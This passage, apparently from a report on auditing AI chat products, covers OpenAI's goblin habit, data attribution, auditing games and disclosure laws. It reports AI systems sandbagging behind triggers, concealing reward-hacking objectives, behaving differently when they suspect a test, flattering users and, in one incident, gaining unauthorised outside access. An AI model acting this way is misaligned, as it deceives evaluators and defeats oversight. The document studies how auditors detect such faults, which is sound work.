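This evidence is suggestive, but a second reward that favoured whimsy everywhere could have produced the same parallel rise. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would have tested that. The post-mortem describes no such ablation, and neither does OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o.

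Experiments on small open models show that a habit trained under one system prompt can spread to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and tested them under others. Qwen3-4B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts.

A habit taught under a "Playful Mentor" prompt appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. But when a model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the average gap across three later training prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. So if ChatGPT already had a mild goblin habit, for which there is weak evidence in the older chat logs, the effects of the Nerdy training may have spread more easily. This is only a guess, because Zhao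 and colleagues taught the habit by example instead of by reward, and their models were probably far smaller than ChatGPT's.

OpenAI then found that goblins had entered the data for a later model, GPT-5.5. Developers sometimes reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. An outsider would have needed access to the data to run this search.

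OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Outsiders with enough traffic could see this increase, but they couldn't know when training had started. Finally, OpenAI used Codex's published system prompt to tell GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

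Before OpenAI explained this, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested five GPT models through the API, usually asking each question ten times. GPT-5.5 produced no goblins when asked to name a creature or discuss fantasy, so the article concluded that the habit probably didn't come from preference training. But ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and a one-word answer can't contain a metaphor. The blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a few human raters liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their preference. His guess was fairly close, but outsiders could not confirm it.

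### Comparing saved copies of the model

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. If $f(M)$ is how often model $M$ shows a fault, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the checkpoints before and after a stage, the fault's frequency changes by $f(M_2) - f(M_1)$ over that stage. This change is easy to calculate if the developer releases the checkpoints, as the research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models.

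*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, used two of these checkpoints. The researchers generated 100 answers to each of 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. OLMo 2 7B gave harmful answers far more often after preference tuning than before. The increase disappeared when the researchers removed the formatting instruction, so an auditor who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed the fault.

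The stage responsible can differ even between two sizes of one model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when OLMo 2 wrote stories:

| Model | Reduction from fine-tuning | Reduction from preference tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

It would therefore be risky to diagnose GPT-6 by analogy with an open model.

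Even a full set of checkpoints from one training run may not show which stage caused a fault. Each stage starts from the weights the last one produced, so a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out. The study compares five sequences, including one with preference tuning before reinforcement learning and one with the order reversed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes six versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. These designs can reveal interactions between stages, but they require training additional models.

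Outsiders usually have no intermediate checkpoints for a closed model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are both finished products, so a difference between them could come from any stage of training.

### Tracing a fault to training examples

Training-data attribution tries to identify the particular examples that taught a behaviour. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates how much likelier an answer $y$ would become if training gave slightly more weight to an example $z$:

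$$I(z, y) = \nabla L(y)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. The gradients $\nabla L$ measure how small changes to the weights would affect the loss on each text, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A large positive value means that $z$ pushed the model towards $y$.

The calculation needs the weights and the training data, and it takes too much computation to run on trillions of tokens of pre-training text. Researchers mostly apply such methods to the much smaller datasets used in later training, or use approximations that need less computation. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple methods based on a model's activations can perform competitively and run 20 times faster.

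Goodfire used a method of this kind to trace OLMo 2's harmful answers. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations for refusals from those for harmful answers, which gave a direction associated with the fault. They ranked about 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer tended to comply with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused.

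They tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating the preference tuning:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from 4 of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

This is strong evidence about the cause, because retraining on altered data is an ablation. Ai2 (2026) says its release of the preference pairs, checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations made such work possible. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its openness, but Goodfire's experiment would have been impossible on a closed model.

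Other attempts have worked poorly. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tried several attribution methods on Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. For most behaviours, removing the examples they selected worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing a selected 10% of documents didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Training on coding problems alone brought out many of the same habits.

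One explanation is that the model had already learned to act like an assistant earlier in training, and almost any fine-tuning data could bring out that behavior. In that case, no small set of examples is responsible for it. Refusal was the main exception, and since the fault Goodfire studied was a failure to refuse, the two results may be compatible.

The same methods did work when the researchers planted bad examples. Such tests are common because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes, nobody knows the true cause of a behaviour in a real dataset. These tests probably make attribution look easier than it is.

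In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a search program that needs only black-box access to find odd behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. But to trace faults to training data, they used Tülu 3, an open model whose data is public.

Tülu 3 sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contained about 250 examples of correctly rejecting false claims of the same form, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about real inventions, and the false denials became less common. The rate of false denials also fell when they left out the larger dataset that trained the model to push back against users, so the fault didn't come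 from the 250 examples alone.

### Searching the training text

Searching for matching words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the model's training data. The tool keeps the passages least likely to match by chance and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It is this fast because the developers sorted the text in advance, like the words in a dictionary.

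Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. The model might have produced the same words without it, and could have learned an idea from documents that phrase it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code broke up the tool's matches in longer passages.

The presence of relevant training data does not prove that it had much effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found that mathematics made up about 5% of an OLMo model's fine-tuning data and 8% of its preference data, yet the model scored only 8.5% on a standard mathematics test.

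OpenAI's own text search found mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's data, but a text search would not have found the reward that put them there. OpenAI could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own models, but outsiders can't because they don't have the training text to search.

### Traits that pass through generated data

The goblins also show that a fault can originate before the stage where it first appears. Suppose an auditor had all of GPT-5.5's checkpoints and found that goblins first became common during fine-tuning. That would be correct, but the fine-tuning examples may have contained goblins because of a reward used on an earlier model. The auditor would need to know which model wrote each example and how that model had been trained. OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 models.

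Mentions of goblins are visible in the text, but some traits seem to pass between models through data that never mentions them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiments, for example, researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

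Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that a preference can pass from one model to another through ordinary prose. A teacher model instructed to love an animal paraphrased unrelated text, and training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference passed on even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Neither OpenAI's filter for creature words nor a person reading the data could catch a preference passed on this way.

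How far this applies to commercial training is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, the effect may matter less when developers train the whole model. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

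### How a prompt can hide a trained fault

Telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins did not change its weights. If the instruction works well, an auditor using black-box tests can't distinguish GPT-5.5 with the instruction from a model that never learned the habit.

In an example from *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the author asked GPT-5.2 for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". The model answered "goblin" 8 times out of 10 with no system prompt, but never with the Codex prompt. That difference is too large to be chance, although the Codex prompt is more than 3,500 words long and other lines in it may have contributed.

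A patch can also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. A prompt telling it to refuse reduced the share it accepted to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none with or without that prompt. An auditor who tested the trained model only with the prompt would underestimate the effect of training. The fault could also return at full strength in any product that used the same weights without the safety prompt. Chatbot Arena, for instance, gave GPT-5.5 no instruction about goblins.

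Outsiders can remove the patch from Codex with a command OpenAI published, which starts the program without the lines about goblins in its instructions. ChatGPT users have no equivalent command. Running the same tasks in Codex with and without those lines would show how much of the habit remains in the weights.

Many people first learned of the habit from the published instruction banning it, which appears twice in the Codex prompt, as Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* notes. If OpenAI had kept the prompt secret, the ban would have made the habit harder to notice.

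Outsiders still have little evidence about whether later models are better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's September 2026 notes on how its GPT-6 models write and found goals and selected examples, but no overall rate of verbal tics.

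## How much more can auditors diagnose with deeper access?

OpenAI traced its models' references to goblins using reward scores and training data that no outsider had. Auditors disagree about how often they need this kind of access and how often questioning the system is enough.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

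Casper and colleagues begin by noting that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that only an unusual input would reveal, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. O'Neil replied that a good audit uses all the historical data the auditor can get, rather than relying on guesses, and that these data show how the system treated actual people.

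O'Neil agreed that black-box access keeps auditors from studying components separately, but didn't see this as a flaw. In O'Neil's view, auditors should decide whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix the system can work out where.

Casper and colleagues warn that black-box results can mislead. A system might pass statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers in only the tested cases. O'Neil doesn't mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a battery of tests.

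The two sides are closer on explanations than they sound, since both doubt many of them. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods often fail to identify what caused a decision, and language models' accounts of their own reasoning tend not to reflect how they reached their answers. O'Neil considers nearly all explanations of algorithms nonsense and would rather test for harm. Casper and colleagues add that black-box audits give developers little help with repairs beyond more examples to train on. O'Neil answered that an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest.

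Much of this disagreement is about what an audit is for. O'Neil wants to show that a system harms people, which requires only enough bad outcomes and a standard to judge them by. ProPublica's work on COMPAS was of this kind. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to explain harm and to rule it out, and outputs alone are much weaker evidence for either. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only when the message contains one particular six-digit number. An auditor who tries 10,000 different numbers has a 1% chance of finding it, and 10,000 good answers would look like strong evidence of safety.

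White-box access offers another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably has no information to pander with. (A failed classifier could also just be a poor one, so this isn't proof.)

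O'Neil's approach suits systems like COMPAS, which make the same kind of decision about many people and keep a record of each decision. It is harder to apply to chat products, because the company holds the past conversations. O'Neil gets such data from clients, or from regulators who insist on it, and having these records arguably already counts as outside-the-box access. O'Neil's division of labour also depends on someone trustworthy looking for the cause. When OpenAI or xAI explains its own failure, the explanation comes from the people who fix the system, and it needs checking.

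### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, which means seeking high scores without doing what the scores were meant to encourage, and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

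The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The game also had no models free of hidden objectives, so it couldn't measure how often auditors wrongly report one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in detecting sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a trigger. The other three were innocent, although two of those had distracting quirks such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

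In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly classified all three benign models as sandbaggers and declared one of the two actual sandbaggers the only model fit for deployment. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the harmless quirks, and the team didn't trust them.

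In the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training that same sandbagger on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which exposed the sandbagging. The team also became less suspicious of one innocent model, but lost confidence in its correct accusation against the other sandbagger. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if it had called them all innocent.

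Later analysis suggested that the same training would probably have exposed the second sandbagger, but the team ran out of time to try it. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved with this training, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The game suggests that auditors gain more from changing a model than from only looking inside it, but one blue team and five models are too few to give reliable success rates. The rules also forbade the blue team to work out which original model each of the five came from, because the team could then have compared their scores. A real developer could easily supply that information, and an auditor who had it might have identified both sandbagging models without access to the weights.

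### Automated auditors

People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so more recent studies use AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

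With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them needed access to the model's internals. Each used a second AI model to write many varied inputs for an unusual way of sampling the target, such as having it continue plain text or write the user's next message. These tools need control over the exact text that reaches the model, which chat apps don't give their users, so they require better black-box access than most outsiders have.

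Tools that read or altered the model's activations gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. The table shows the average change from chat alone, in percentage points:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained to conceal it by example | Trained with confessions as negative examples too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
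| From sample conversations showing it | About 0 | −3.8 |

In the hardest group, at the bottom right, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

The agent was partly to blame, and a stronger auditor might have got more from the same evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating at programming by hard-coding the expected test results. A white-box tool found features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

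Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, isolate the value of internal evidence more cleanly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to describe a false rule. An automated auditor saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. Its accuracy was:

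| Evidence besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (white-box) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each item in the input contributed to the decision. When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked best. When the models described a false rule, asking was slightly worse than not asking, while relevance patching remained about as accurate. An outside auditor usually doesn't know whether a model's explanation is true, so evidence that doesn't depend on it is worth having even if it adds only about four points. Most of the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

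Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retested 80 of Pando's models and found that they had become worse at general chat and that their reasoning text was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Planting the same rules with a gentler training method avoided much of this damage. One white-box tool, the logit lens, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but Pando may understate what some tools can do on undamaged models.

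Wang and colleagues also planted demographic biases in medical language models, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor examined 163 of these models. All three white-box tools it tried helped it find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding an age bias. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

Each of these models has a deliberately planted fault, usually added by brief extra training on narrow data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such faults may be easier to find than those that emerge diffusely. Jordan Taylor, the sandbagging study's first author, gave a similar personal view on the forum LessWrong. Taylor thinks auditors can usually find planted goals that a model is aware of, but may be playing on "easy-mode" today.

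### Clinical models audited by queries alone

The best evidence for O'Neil's side comes from two November 2026 studies of clinical prediction models, which calculate a risk from a patient's details.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. They planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed a threshold. GPT-6 Astra then examined each network with a tool that could run calculations. The tool held the network's weights in some runs and only returned predictions in others. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 without them.

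The researchers trained another network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three without. In separate runs, when Astra had the weights in its prompt but couldn't run calculations, it became unreliable once a network had a few thousand weights. For these networks, being able to run calculations mattered far more than seeing the weights.

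In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the same researchers then used real data from a large stroke trial. They trained eight models and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw: an underestimated risk for a subgroup, a reversed risk factor, or an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. Astra audited each flawed copy three times and saw only its predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those.

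Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small. On the eight clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, and the average list was longer than for the flawed models. A report of a serious flaw from Astra was therefore weak evidence that the model had one.

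A short program that the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and so did Astra, because the prompt named the three kinds to report. As Liu and Yang acknowledge, the study therefore doesn't show what Astra would find without being told what to look for. It also gave Astra the weights of only two models, both clean, so it doesn't test whether the weights help find flaws.

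#### Why chat products are harder

The stroke models take 25 inputs, 21 of which are yes-or-no questions. These 21 have about 2.1 million combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive $10^{50}$ different ten-token messages.

The stroke models also return an exact number, which is always the same for the same input. A planted underestimate lowered the log-odds by 1.0, enough to turn a 20% risk of death into about 8%, so comparing a few similar patients could reveal it. A chat product's answers vary at random, so detecting even a doubled failure rate can take thousands of prompts.

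Queries may also be scarce. Liu and Yang mention another study of small clinical networks, in which an auditor with a limited number of queries and no calculator did worse than one that could read the weights. They suggest that the result is determined by how many queries and how much computation an auditor can use. An outsider testing a chat app faces rate limits and bot detection, and so is probably closer to the position of the query-limited auditor than to Astra's.

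Finally, each clinical model is a single component that doesn't change, and the auditor can see all of its inputs. A chat product may add memory and search results that the auditor can't see, and the company may replace the model during the audit. The clinical results still show that access to weights can be unnecessary when an auditor can query a small, stable model without limit and knows what sort of flaw to look for.

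### When a model suspects a test

Auditors who can only query a system have to assume that it behaves the same way under test as in use. Apollo Research, which tests leading AI models for deception, explains why this assumption may fail in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's reasoning that it might be under test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning, so they couldn't have run either experiment.

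Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough, because the model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for unwritten suspicions and found them at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

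Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need the model's full reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested in its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo Research tests models for the major developers, so it stands to gain from deeper access. But the o3 experiment is good evidence that this suspicion can change a model's behaviour, and repeating the same black-box tests would not have revealed that.

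A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most when auditors are looking for deliberate deception. It is unlikely to explain why a request went to the wrong server or a search returned an old page. Auditors can partly avoid the problem by studying conversations that were never tests, such as donated chats, much as O'Neil's historical records allow for scoring tools. But donated chats are unlikely to contain the rare, high-stakes situations that worry Apollo Research.

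### What access to the model leaves out

Nearly all of these experiments examine the model's internals but not the product layer. *Pando*, *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game all plant their faults by training the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scored safety benchmarks on eight dimensions and found that they have a related gap, giving too little attention to how systems behave in deployment.

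The stroke study is an exception, perhaps by accident. Liu and Yang planted each flaw in the software that returned the predictions and left the trained model unchanged. An auditor with access only to the weights of a "flawed" model would have found nothing wrong.

The misrouted Claude requests of 2025, the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning and, if xAI's account is right, Grok's posts about Hitler all involved changes outside the weights. Access to the weights would still have helped somewhat, because an auditor could have run the model on a separate machine with the same input and compared its answers with the product's. If only the product's answers had been bad, the fault would probably have been in the software around the model. To find the faulty part, the auditor would then have needed the prompt, the routing rules or the change log.

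Deeper access to the model helps more when training caused the fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins. Even then, an auditor can't read reward scores or training data from the weights.

An auditing game could compare these kinds of access. The organisers would build a chat product and plant one fault in its prompt, memory software, router or weights. One team would get ordinary accounts, another the weights, and a third ordinary accounts plus a dated log of every change. The organisers would also give each team fault-free copies of the product to measure how often it raised a false alarm. Most of these faults would be easy to plant, since editing a prompt or a routing rule doesn't require training a model.

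## What disclosure and access do current laws and agreements require?

Auditors rarely see a developer's weights, prompts or change logs unless the developer agrees or the law requires it. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the broadest legal power to demand them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety documents, and Illinois will also require yearly outside audits starting in 2028. These laws mostly concern trained models and very severe risks, so they often don't cover failures like ChatGPT's flattery or Claude Code's lost reasoning.

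### What the EU can ask for

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from a system built on it, such as ChatGPT. Most of the disclosure duties that now apply to chatbot developers concern the model. Every provider must keep technical documentation up to date, give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, notes. OpenAI presumably published its brief summary for Astra to meet this requirement.

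Models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The provider must test the model with adversarial prompts, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider's documentation must also describe, where applicable, how software components feed into one another. This description could help an investigator work out where an error entered, but it goes to regulators, not the public.

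The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the EU AI Office's first formal requests for information to August 24. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties.

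In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Before the requests were made, the AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient.

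Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. That exemption wouldn't protect a company whose released product had failed.

#### When the Commission can look inside

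Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Office can do this when the information it has requested is not enough to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

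A separate regulation setting out the procedure entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's draft was more detailed than Article 92 about what access could mean. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* lists internal access, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify it.

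An evaluator with all of that could probably have found the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025, since they were in routing and serving software. But the Commission would have needed a reason to open an evaluation, and occasional garbled answers might not count as a systemic risk.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to carry out many evaluations. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 people on the new enforcement team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 by 2030.

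An outsider who finds a problem can't demand access under Article 92, but can report it. Mätzler describes a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a separate channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. The clinic whose chatbot gives dangerous advice could use the business channel if it suspected that the underlying model was at fault.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, will now apply in 2027 and 2028. These rules matter to auditors because they require systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Ordinary chat products usually fall outside this category, so the rules wouldn't require OpenAI to log what ChatGPT retrieved for a user's question about medicines. Before the EU adopted the delay, Lawfare noted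 that it would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

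That chapter asks for more information about the product than the Act does. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model that includes the system prompt. The developer must usually also let independent evaluators test the model. The evaluators should get enough access for their tests, including, "as appropriate", the model's activations, token probabilities and reasoning text, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

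The word "appropriate" lets a developer give deep access for a test of deception and only API access for a simpler test, which is reasonable. But the developer initially decides what access each test needs, and the Code gives an evaluator who disagrees no right to more. The AI Office can object, though perhaps only after the model is in use.

The Code also provides for testing after release. Signatories should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, its reasoning text, and a version with few safeguards. This is close to the access Apollo Research wants, but it covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Flattery of individual users is hard to classify as one of these risks.

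The report on the model also goes out of date. Developers must update it when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. OpenAI updated the prompt and the model behind GPT-5.2 Instant within three weeks, so a prompt filed with the AI Office could easily differ from the one in use when a failure occurred.

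### Data for researchers under the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has since October 2025 let academic researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks to society. This covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

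The Commission's examples of data that researchers might request include the results of A/B tests on new features. No other rule discussed here gives academics a way to get such records. X is a designated platform, so a researcher could in principle ask for data on Grok's replies there, including posts that X has since removed. Those data might fill the gap in the public dataset for July 2025. However, the law doesn't guarantee access to model weights, and it doesn't cover chatbots outside designated services.

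### Three similar state laws in the US

The US has no federal law of this kind, but California, New York and Illinois do. The three state laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from Illinois's audit provisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
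| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how narrow this model of regulation is. Its main duties fall on companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks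 without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.

A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly dangerous advice about medicines doesn't meet this definition, even if the total harm is large. The Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. A company could therefore argue that a disaster caused by faulty memory or search software wasn't a catastrophic risk, although it would be hard to tell whether the exclusion applied if the fault came from an interaction between the model and that software.

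Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. But each large developer sets its own criteria for a substantial modification in its framework. If this law had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, the company could have decided that the GPT-4o update was too small to report. Even if it had published a report, it could have met every requirement without mentioning sycophancy. A new system prompt or a change to search would probably not require a report, because neither modifies the model.

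#### What the Illinois auditor will do

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring outside review of these documents. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification.

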